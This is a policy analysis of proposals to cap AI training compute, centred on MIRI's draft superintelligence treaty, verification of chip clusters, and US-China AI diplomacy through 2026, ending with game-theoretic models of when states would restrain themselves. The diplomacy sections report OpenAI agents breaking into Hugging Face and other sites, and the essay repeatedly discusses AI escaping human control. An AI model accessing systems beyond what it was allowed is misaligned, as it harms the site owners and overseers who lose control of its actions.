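The most ambitious red line would ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, has drafted a treaty to do this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets it out article by article. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not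 safely test whether an AI has that capability. Developers also can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it, so a capability test might come too late. The draft therefore limits computation, and presumes that anyone who exceeds the limit without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

### Limits on computation

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, each counted as one FLOP. Models trained with more computation have generally been more capable. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed laws and proposals that limit training computation, including the treaty proposed by Miotti and Wasil and another by Tolga Bilge. The table compares some of these laws and proposals with MIRI's draft.

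| Law or proposal | Threshold (FLOP) | What applies above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Testing, incident reports and security measures |
| American executive order of 2023 | 10²⁶ | Reports to the government |
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | International regulation |
| Bilge | 10²³ | Only a joint international laboratory may develop models |
| Bilge | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Ban |
| MIRI draft | 10²² | Inspectors must approve and monitor training |
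| MIRI draft | 10²⁴ | Ban |

The European law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP may pose a "systemic risk" and gives its developer extra duties, but it does not forbid anyone to exceed that level. Koessler and colleagues think computation works well as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, but is too crude to decide whether a model is acceptable.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional" treaty that would also use a computation threshold to decide which developers to audit. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes could then pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable, but it would have to make that judgment with the same immature tests.

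MIRI's draft relies much more heavily on computation. For any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to submit its code and data, use only approved techniques and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be banned, a limit that leading models of 2025 had already exceeded. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, used about three times that much computation. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit by the middle of that year, and because anyone can download many of them, the draft does not try to withdraw them. It does ban further training of such models above 10²³ FLOP.

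Scher and colleagues write that their numbers should be treated "only as guesses". They use a risk estimate to argue that a limit is necessary, since they consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction unacceptable. But they did not use that estimate to set the limit at 10²⁴. They chose that figure because they expected models below it to be safe with 2025 algorithms, and because it left some margin for better ones. They would probably have proposed the same limit if the estimated risk had been 5 or 20 per cent.

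*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an AI with more computation is more likely to have the skills to escape human control, and could do more damage if it did. This gives reason to expect that a lower cap would reduce the risk, but doesn't show by how much. To derive a cap from an acceptable level of risk, negotiators would need to know the probability of catastrophe at each level of computation, and nobody does. The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests was not derived from an estimate of harm either, but a kiloton is a fixed amount of energy, while what an AI can do with a given amount of computation can change from year to year.

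### Why a fixed cap weakens

Better algorithms let developers get more from each FLOP. By an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If a treaty fixes the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, then after three years a legal training run can produce a model that would once have taken

10²⁴ × 3³ = 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is more than the EU's threshold and slightly above the level at which Bilge would ban training altogether. To keep the permitted capability constant, the parties would have to lower the cap to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP over the same three years.

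Small groups of chips become more dangerous in the same way. MIRI's draft leaves clusters unmonitored if they have no more computing power than 16 H100s, which are Nvidia AI chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about two years to train a model using 10²⁴ operations. If training efficiency tripled every year, then after three years the same chips could train an equally capable model in 27 days.

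Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the computation needed for a given level of performance about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Some recent gains have come from letting a finished model use more computation while it works on a question, and a cap on training computation doesn't restrict that.

One response is to revise the cap often. Miotti and Wasil want governments to meet at least once a year to do so, and other researchers suggest every couple of months. Under MIRI's draft, the head of a technical body could change the limits immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it.

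The draft would also ban research into better training methods for general-purpose AI and into more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They argue that if algorithms kept improving, ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous, and governments would have to monitor those too. If the threefold trend continues, they seem right that a cap on computation can't last without some restriction on research.

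### Checking the chips and the researchers

Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would have to find all its clusters above the 16-chip limit and bring them into declared sites. It would give the technical body a register of their location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory. This tracking is easier because the industry depends on very few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. China's emerging chip industry makes the tracking somewhat less reliable.

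Existing chips are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily locate a data centre with 100,000 H100s from its size and electricity use, and could probably locate one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. At the speed they assume, 1,000 hidden chips could reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days. To find clusters of this size, the agreement would have to rely on sales records, domestic police and informants.

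Inspectors would also have to check what the declared chips were doing. Training a model requires chips to exchange data much faster than running one does, so connecting them with slow cables could let a company run its existing models but not train new ones. Inspectors could also measure electricity use and heat, or repeat part of the declared work to see whether the results matched. Secure monitoring devices inside the chips might allow remote checks, but Scher and colleagues expect the devices to take another two to five years to develop.

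The research ban would be harder to verify. The leading companies employ roughly 5,000 AI researchers, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and track where they work. The draft also offers asylum to people who report violations. But a handful of researchers with ordinary computers could work on an entirely different approach to AI, and they would be much harder to detect than a data centre.

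Any party could request an inspection of a suspicious site, with up to 20 inspections a year in each country, but an executive council would have to approve each one unanimously. The council's initial members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory, as the Soviet delegation wanted to be able to do in the 1958 test-ban talks. Each would still watch the other with its own intelligence services, and a veto would arouse suspicion. But the veto is still a serious weakness, because these two countries are the most able to build superintelligence in secret.

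### Cost, secrecy and concentration of power

Scher and colleagues discuss the main objections to their plan, which are that it would mean giving up useful AI systems, hurt the industry and financial markets, and end the American lead in the technology. They reply that people could keep using existing models, and that the technical body could exempt safe applications such as medicine and self-driving cars. The loss would still be very large, since general-purpose AI might not advance for decades. Their case for accepting that loss starts from a 10 per cent chance of extinction, and someone who believes the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent could reasonably prefer a less restrictive measure.

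They argue against the less burdensome option of waiting and stopping later if AI becomes dangerous, because nobody can predict when that will happen. They add that once a dangerous model exists, governments would also have to control how people use it, which would require more intrusive monitoring than a limit on training.

Another objection is that foreign inspectors might learn military or commercial secrets. The draft allows sensitive sites to admit fewer inspectors and use more automatic monitoring. This might persuade armed forces to accept the agreement, but it would also loosen the checks where a government could most easily hide a forbidden project. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other parties might consider the unequal treatment unfair.

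Critics may also fear that a government could use a register of chips and a list of monitored researchers to strengthen its hold on power. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse in this respect, because a superintelligence might give unrivalled power to whoever controlled it, possibly only one to ten people. This reply is hard to reconcile with the rest of their argument, since they do not expect anyone to be able to control a superintelligence built with present methods. It may still persuade people who are more optimistic about control.

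The draft agreement does less to reassure countries other than the United States and China. At first, those two alone could amend it, and the other parties could only recommend changes. It also permits sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes against any state, including one that never joined, if credible evidence shows it is building superintelligence. The executive council would review each strike, but because it acts by consensus, a council member could probably block any penalty against itself. Scher and colleagues argue that states would defend themselves this way even without the agreement, and that written conditions make abuse less likely.

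### When the limits would end

Most proposals treat a limit on AI as temporary, because safe AI could bring great benefits. Finke examined the ending provisions of other agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol. Some had a fixed term, such as the 15 years of the 1991 nuclear arms treaty, and they generally let countries withdraw. None specified what would have to be achieved before the treaty ended altogether. The Montreal Protocol had less need for such a condition, because nobody was hoping to go back to making CFCs.

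Finke graded several conditions for relaxing a cap on computation.

| Condition | Accuracy in tracking the danger | Ease of verification | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | High |
| No harmful AI incidents | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint international AI project | Medium | High | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Low |

If a cap expires on a fixed date, anyone can verify that the date has passed, but the danger may be no smaller by then, and companies may have spent the time preparing to race ahead. A lack of incidents is weak evidence that lifting the cap is safe, because systems that are safe under it may not be safe without it. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause an incident deliberately.

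Progress in safety is the most relevant condition, but the parties would have to agree on how to recognise it. They might ask a council of experts to forecast the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years, with and without the agreement. This would make a risk estimate part of the treaty. Finke expects governments to resist, because they might disagree with the council about which dangers matter or how cautious to be. The experts would also have to agree with one another, which forecasters of AI risk have failed to do even after months of discussion.

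The parties could require a safety test instead, but passing one may not prove that a system is safe. Finke describes a study in which well-rewarded testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system give harmful answers to ten questions. They often succeeded on individual questions, but none succeeded on all ten. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If the parties to a treaty had accepted the original result as proof of safety, they would have lifted the cap too soon.

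Finke recommends a first term of five years, during which a new organisation would draw up the conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He bases the notice period on the shortest time anyone has taken so far to build a data centre for the most advanced AI, because he worries that a country outside the agreement might catch up with its members.

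Scher and colleagues worry more about a country leaving the agreement. Their draft has no end date and requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, during which the departing country must hand over or disable its larger AI clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Finke warns that states are more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little freedom. North Korea's example supports him. The country announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and kept its programme despite sanctions. A government that had decided to build superintelligence would be unlikely to hand over its chips before leaving.

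## What risk estimates have done in AI diplomacy since 2023

No treaty yet caps what AI developers may build. Since 2023 governments have issued declarations, commissioned scientific reports and accepted voluntary promises from companies. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to contact each other about incidents. Researchers who fear an AI catastrophe did a lot to start this diplomacy, but the resulting documents and agreements include almost none of their estimates of its probability.

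### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

This is a comparative risk assessment without figures. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 50 per cent could sign it, and so could someone who put it at 0.1 per cent but thought governments were neglecting the risk. The word "alongside" puts AI on the same list as nuclear war without claiming that the two are equally dangerous. This vagueness helped rival companies and their critics sign the same text, but the text also did not specify what anyone should do.

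Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, took up the warning that October, shortly before hosting the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. He told people not to lose sleep over losing control of AI and said some experts thought it would never happen. But he argued that leaders had to act because the consequences would be incredibly serious, however unlikely the risk was, and because so many developers were themselves giving warnings. The developers' warnings probably mattered more, since a politician can point to worried experts much more easily than defend a percentage.

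At Bletchley, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models but did not say how likely it was. Britain also launched what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI). At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to set their own thresholds for severe risks, and 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on such thresholds too.

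The Bletchley summit also led to an international scientific review under Bengio. The first full *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025 with contributions from nearly a hundred experts, gave no probability of catastrophe. It said that some experts considered a loss of human control implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the harm would be so severe. This described the disagreement honestly, but negotiators could not calculate anything from it. The ozone forecasts of the 1980s were also unstable, but economists could convert a percentage of ozone lost into deaths and compare those with the cost of a cut.

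Governments then became less interested in the risk of human extinction. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration, and Britain complained that the text did too little on national security.

### Appeals and a United Nations panel

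In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including several Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. A month later the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a call to ban superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it.

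Neither appeal included a probability. The second put the burden of proof on developers, as the biologists who opposed mirror bacteria had done. But AI companies and their governments expect enormous benefits from more capable systems, so this argument is harder to win without numbers for AI than for mirror bacteria.

The UN General Assembly took a more cautious approach in August 2025, creating a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises evidence without recommending policies, and its mandate excludes military uses. The United States still objected to the panel, and voted against the list of members in February 2026.

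### The break-ins of 2026

American policy towards China was changing before AI agents caused a public scandal. In May 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing and agreed to start a new round of AI safety talks, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, so the attack cannot explain the decision to talk.

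In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill all humans, NDTV reported. On 12 September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. In November he also proposed legislation, including audits and measures to manage the pace of development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

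The White House responded with a voluntary agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a deal with six companies that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. On 3 December officials and the companies set dates, which are listed in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026). Each company is to form a monitoring team and hire an external auditor by the end of December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date.

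One of the promised controls is meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". What happened in July can fairly be described as unexpected access of this kind. The published milestones set no maximum probability of catastrophe and no cap on computation.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng prepared the September agreement in New York. Their officials discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. A Chinese commerce ministry spokesman quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) described this as the first dialogue on AI and said it took place within the existing trade consultations. Trade officials, rather than arms control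 negotiators, therefore led the talks.

Trump and Xi then met in Washington. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Each government published its own account of what the leaders had settled. The November entries in the table come from Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), which compares Bessent's account with that of Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency.

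| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Talks (September) | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November | A "China-US AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November |
| Incidents (September) | A communication channel for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for "AI incidents" |
| Human control (November) | Humans take part in any military decision that AI makes, and AI does not act alone in major military actions | Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control |

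The two governments differ even over what to call the technology. Trump calls all AI "super intelligence", and the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) used "artificial intelligence" throughout. This could cause confusion, because campaigners who want to ban superintelligence mean systems far beyond today's, while an American official may use the word for existing AI such as chatbots.

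The November understanding on military AI is even looser. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that it appeared in no written statement after the talks, and that the public learned of it from a television interview with Bessent. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. They have not decided which military actions count as major or how much a human has to do, and even an officer with ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is at least formally involved in the decision.

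War on the Rocks (2026) classifies the September measures as confidence-building rather than arms control. They are voluntary, have no verification or enforcement, and do not restrict either country's AI development. The precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. American leaders used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 2013 the two governments extended a related system to cover cyber incidents, and in 2016 Barack Obama used the hotline to warn Vladimir Putin about election interference. Such arrangements are easy to abandon. In 2023, after invading Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing the information about its armed forces that an earlier European agreement required.

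A channel could still be useful after an incident like the one in July. The researcher Christopher LaRoche asked in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if its AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure. If such break-ins happened twice a year and each had a 1 in 200 chance of provoking retaliation, the yearly chance of retaliation would be about 1 per cent. Halving the chance each time with a quick explanation would reduce the yearly figure to about 0.5 per cent, even with the same number of break-ins.

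This benefit depends on details that the governments have not published. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the text defines an "incident" and who sits at each end of the line. A government might also hesitate to admit that its own country's system caused an incident, since the call would reveal a capability and a failure to control it.

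Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release. The Chinese account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that officials had scheduled the next formal AI dialogue for 27 November, again as part of the trade consultations.

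### Probabilities or incidents

The July attack seems to have influenced the form of the September agreement more than any probability estimate did. The agreement created a channel for incidents, and AI agents had just caused some prominent ones. OpenAI admitted that its agents had also broken into other sites, including an Australian government data portal. When Bessent defended the proposed channel, he compared AI with "any cross-border activity" and said that the two leading AI powers should become more transparent, but he gave no estimate of the chance of a catastrophe.

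Hinton and the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger both gave widely reported estimates of extinction risk in September. Officials therefore heard the numbers and the news of break-ins at about the same time, and the timing does not show which influenced them. There had also been a relevant incident before July. War on the Rocks mentions a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China that spring, during American operations against Iran. Fear of such mistakes may have encouraged the leaders to agree to talks in May, although neither government has said so.

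The United States also had reasons to talk that did not depend on fear of AI. Former officials told Chow that safety talks would give it valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve discussions. Chan considers an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

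British policy gives clearer evidence, because the prime minister has explained his reasons in public. Andy Burnham, who took office in July, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the world was nearing a dangerous tipping point. He cited a letter from AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

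Burnham then said that hackers had used AI tools in an attack that forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, though investigators had not established who was responsible. He also said that Britain had seen more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. But IBTimes UK describes the November figure as a count of reports to the National Cyber Security Centre, and organisations may report more AI-assisted attacks simply because they have started looking for them.

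Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027. It would commit countries to keep humans in control of AI, make developers disclose risks and incidents, let independent experts assess companies, and ensure that the public benefits. He began this campaign in September, before the November attacks, which may have made the compact seem more urgent. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports that his first UN speech combined the campaign with an AI defence partnership with the United States.

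The warnings of 2023 probably influenced Burnham indirectly. They helped bring about the Bletchley summit, where Britain launched AISI, whose letter he quoted three years later. AISI gave him a qualitative judgement from people who test the models. This was easier to defend in Parliament than a survey median, but it did not show how large a sacrifice the risk would justify.

### Reasons to refuse restraint

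Trump told the November summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. He called the technology "almost completely good" but conceded that it had "some bad elements" and that governments had to be careful with it. The incident channel and voluntary accord he has signed are consistent with this view, because they place little burden on American companies, whereas an international limit could end their lead.

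Officials can accept the forecasts and still fear a rival. An official who believes that AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe may also believe that American restraint would only let China build the same system first, with weaker safeguards. Humanity would face at least as much danger, and the United States would have lost its military advantage. Bessent argues similarly that American laboratories need to stay ahead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI. China's latest five-year plan likewise calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology.

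The argument is strongest against restraint by one country alone and weaker against a mutual limit that both could verify, but neither government seems to expect such a limit. Washington is instead trying to limit what China can build. In November it imposed new restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in data centres abroad. The Straits Times article *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites a forecast that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 per cent. The controls restrict computation, but they are designed to preserve an American advantage, so Beijing has little reason to see them as a step towards shared restraint.

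Doubts about the forecasts add to the resistance. If the probabilities are only guesses, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, a government that gives up medical advances or economic growth in response is trading a fairly certain benefit for a speculative one. The industry's warnings are also less persuasive because some of the people who signed the 2023 statement went on to build more capable systems. They may still have been sincere, since each company may think it would build such systems more safely than its competitors. But a sceptical minister can reasonably ask why the government should restrain an activity that the signatories have continued.

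Even sympathetic governments have to allow for American opposition. According to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* ("A 'coalition of the willing' for AI"), a summary of Politico reporting, Burnham is expected to avoid any substantive move when he takes over the G20 from Trump in Miami this month, and will probably start with private talks. One person familiar with the plan said success would be a huge victory for the middle powers, but a compact without the United States and China would leave out the two countries that matter most.

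Some American legislators want to go much further than the president. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, responded in November to an essay on superintelligence by Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang. She called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, and said this could not wait until 2027.

### What pollsters have asked

Polls suggest that many Americans favour limits on AI, but the results depend on what respondents are asked to give up. In June 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research group, asked American adults whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction. It estimated that 59 per cent agreed and 26 per cent disagreed. Respondents could agree that something "should be a global priority" without accepting any sacrifice, so their agreement shows concern about AI rather than support for any particular restriction.

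The Future of Life Institute came closer to asking about policy when it polled 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. Sixty-four per cent wanted nobody to develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or wanted nobody to develop it at all. The total therefore includes people who would accept the technology once it was proven safe. The institute was also campaigning for a ban at the time.

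Neither question mentioned a probability, so the results cannot show whether people would support stricter limits if they heard that the risk was 20 per cent rather than 1 per cent. A pollster could test this by giving randomly chosen groups different figures and then asking them all the same question about a specific limit, including its cost. The effect might well be small, since Ingram's graphics about nuclear winter, which described billions of deaths, reduced support for a nuclear strike by only about three percentage points. Stated odds may be even less effective, because the public's estimates of extinction risk change enormously when a pollster asks for odds instead of a percentage.

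### AI beside the bomb

Supporters of international controls often compare AI with nuclear weapons. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that superintelligence might eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Researchers at Chatham House soon replied that the nuclear model of governance would not work for AI.

The comparison is sound in that rivals can share a danger. Neither the United States nor China would gain from a war started by a machine's mistake, and each benefits if the other's systems are safe. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline even though they didn't trust each other. AI may also affect nuclear risk directly. War on the Rocks cites research in which some language models, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, were more likely to recommend nuclear options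 in simulated crises.

It is a much poorer guide to arms control. War on the Rocks argues that AI's many civilian and military uses make cheating hard to detect and make states reluctant to reveal what their systems can do. AI is also progressing so quickly that governments cannot tell how much military advantage they would be giving up. The timing is also poor, because the great powers have shown little interest in new limits even on nuclear weapons since New START expired.

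The evidence of harm also differs between nuclear weapons and AI. Governments had seen what an atomic bomb did to Hiroshima before they negotiated over nuclear weapons, so later disputes were mostly about how likely a war was and how far its effects would spread. AI experts disagree about whether the worst outcome is even possible, as well as how likely it is.

Losing control of AI would be more like a laboratory pandemic than a nuclear war. Threatening to retaliate can deter a nuclear rival, but it has no effect on a virus or an AI system that has escaped from its makers, and the country that released it may suffer as much as any other. The 2023 statement mentioned both pandemics and nuclear war, but diplomats have mostly drawn on the nuclear comparison. Their hotlines and promises of human control could help prevent a war between states that misread each other, but would do much less to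 stop a system that nobody controls.

People who want to build AI faster also use nuclear history. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" reflects a similar view. The atomic bomb of 1945 may persuade people that the first country to build a powerful technology gains an advantage, but people who think of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 may conclude that both sides need protection from it.

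## How high a risk must be before states restrain themselves

Under the expected-loss test, a single decision-maker should give up an activity when its expected harm exceeds its benefit. A state that builds a dangerous technology bears only part of the expected harm and cannot control what other states build. The risk at which one state would stop alone can therefore be much higher than the risk at which all states would be better off stopping together.

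### Two thresholds

Suppose N states are considering the same technology. Each state that goes ahead gains b and adds q to the chance of a catastrophe in which every state would lose L. Going ahead adds qL to a state's own expected loss, so a state should hold back on its own when q exceeds b/L. Going ahead also adds qL to every other state's expected loss, so the states together should hold back when q exceeds b/(NL).

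If b is 1, L is 20 and there are five states, the two thresholds are 5 per cent and 1 per cent.

| Risk each state adds | Net gain to a state from going ahead | Result for each state if all five go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | +0.9 | +0.5 |
| 2% | +0.6 | −1 |
| 7% | −0.4 | −6 |

If the risk is 0.5 per cent, a ban would make everyone worse off, while at 7 per cent each state has reason to stop whatever the others do. A treaty matters most when the risk is between 1 and 5 per cent, because every state gains by going ahead but all of them lose if they all do. The US government's estimates for ozone put the country well above the level at which a state has reason to stop on its own, since they showed that it would benefit from cutting CFCs even if no other country cut them.

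States rarely have equal amounts at stake. At a risk of 2 per cent, a treaty spares each state an expected loss of 2. A state that gains 3 from the technology would refuse to sign unless the other four paid it at least 1. They could afford this because the treaty leaves each of them better off by 1.

### When one developer is enough

The calculation assumes that each state adds its own share of the risk, as each nuclear test added fallout. But if a single uncontrolled system could destroy everyone, the chance of catastrophe might be about the same whether one state builds superintelligence or five do.

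If one of five states stops while the other four go ahead, it gives up its benefit without reducing the risk. It therefore has no reason to stop, even if the chance of catastrophe is 50 per cent and its expected loss is ten times its gain. But if the other four have already stopped, the fifth alone determines whether the risk remains, and it should stop too if the chance exceeds 5 per cent. Above that level, states would want to keep a universal ban once it existed, but none would want to stop alone.

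Such a ban also needs every state to judge the risk correctly. If each of the five has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the technology is safe, and their mistakes are independent, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one will go ahead.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study a similar problem in which two companies can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and a disaster may end both companies' profits whenever the leading company is ahead of that research. Only the leader can reduce the risk by slowing down. Both companies race when the risk is low and keep pace with safety research when it is high, even without a government forcing them to. At intermediate levels of risk, they may do either, depending on what each expects of the other.

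Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that can either race or keep pace with safety research. If racing carries a constant yearly chance of disaster, and profits would grow by 10 per cent a year if both raced but 4 per cent if both kept pace, both are better off slowing down once that chance exceeds 6 per cent, the difference between the two growth rates. They may still race at somewhat higher risks if each expects the other to. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a company that hides its progress can build a longer lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. The companies in the model care only about profit, so a government that also cared about its citizens' lives should slow down at a lower risk.

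### Fear of a rival's victory

A government may also fear that a rival will build superintelligence safely and use it to dominate everyone else. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes this fear in a model of two states that can each race or pause. A state that races moves faster, but if it wins there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, a figure based on expert surveys. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. C is the loss from a catastrophe on the same scale.

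Each of two evenly matched states would pause alongside its rival if C were at least 1.6, but would pause while its rival raced only if C were at least 8.9. Between those values, each state wants to do whatever the other does, so the two need to trust each other. The paper's formulas also give thresholds for other levels of risk.

| Chance of catastrophe if the winner raced | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause if the rival races | Chance of winning for a state that pauses alone |
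|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 | 38% |
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 | 18% |
| 30% | 0.6 | 21 | 5% |

A higher risk makes it easier for states to pause together but harder for one to pause alone. The model assumes that a state gains speed in proportion to the danger it accepts, so a cautious state facing a very reckless rival is almost certain to lose. If that assumption is right, higher risk estimates strengthen the case for a treaty without making any state more willing to pause first.

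The thresholds also depend on how much better winning is than losing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether the winner could dominate the losers completely. If a safe defeat were worth 0.3 instead of nothing, the thresholds at a 15 per cent risk would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. A state that is behind is harder to persuade to hold back than one that is ahead, because it has more to gain from neglecting safety.

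This model leaves out other dangers of racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that the United States might lose the race it started, and warns that a race could cause a war. Governments can count missiles but not AI capabilities, so two rivals could each believe they would win. A government that feared losing its nuclear deterrent might also be quicker to shoot in a crisis, even if the fear was mistaken.

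Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium may be closer to states' self-interest than critics assume, and cite polls, expert statements and AI summits as signs that the perceived harm of losing control is rising. These signs are weak evidence, because states' fear of losing the race may have risen just as fast. The model's "pause" is also milder than a lasting ban, because one state still eventually wins the prize safely after both pause, while under a ban neither would. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

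### How much extinction risk would faster growth justify?

These models take the harm from a catastrophe as given. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for the wealth AI might bring.

He first imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. A typical American estimate puts the value of a year of life at about $250,000, six times what an average person consumes in a year. By that measure, a 1 per cent chance of extinction is as bad as losing 6 per cent of consumption. This is less than the growth the AI brings, so society should use it. At a 2 per cent chance, the equivalent loss is 12 per cent, which exceeds the growth, so society should shut the AI down at once.

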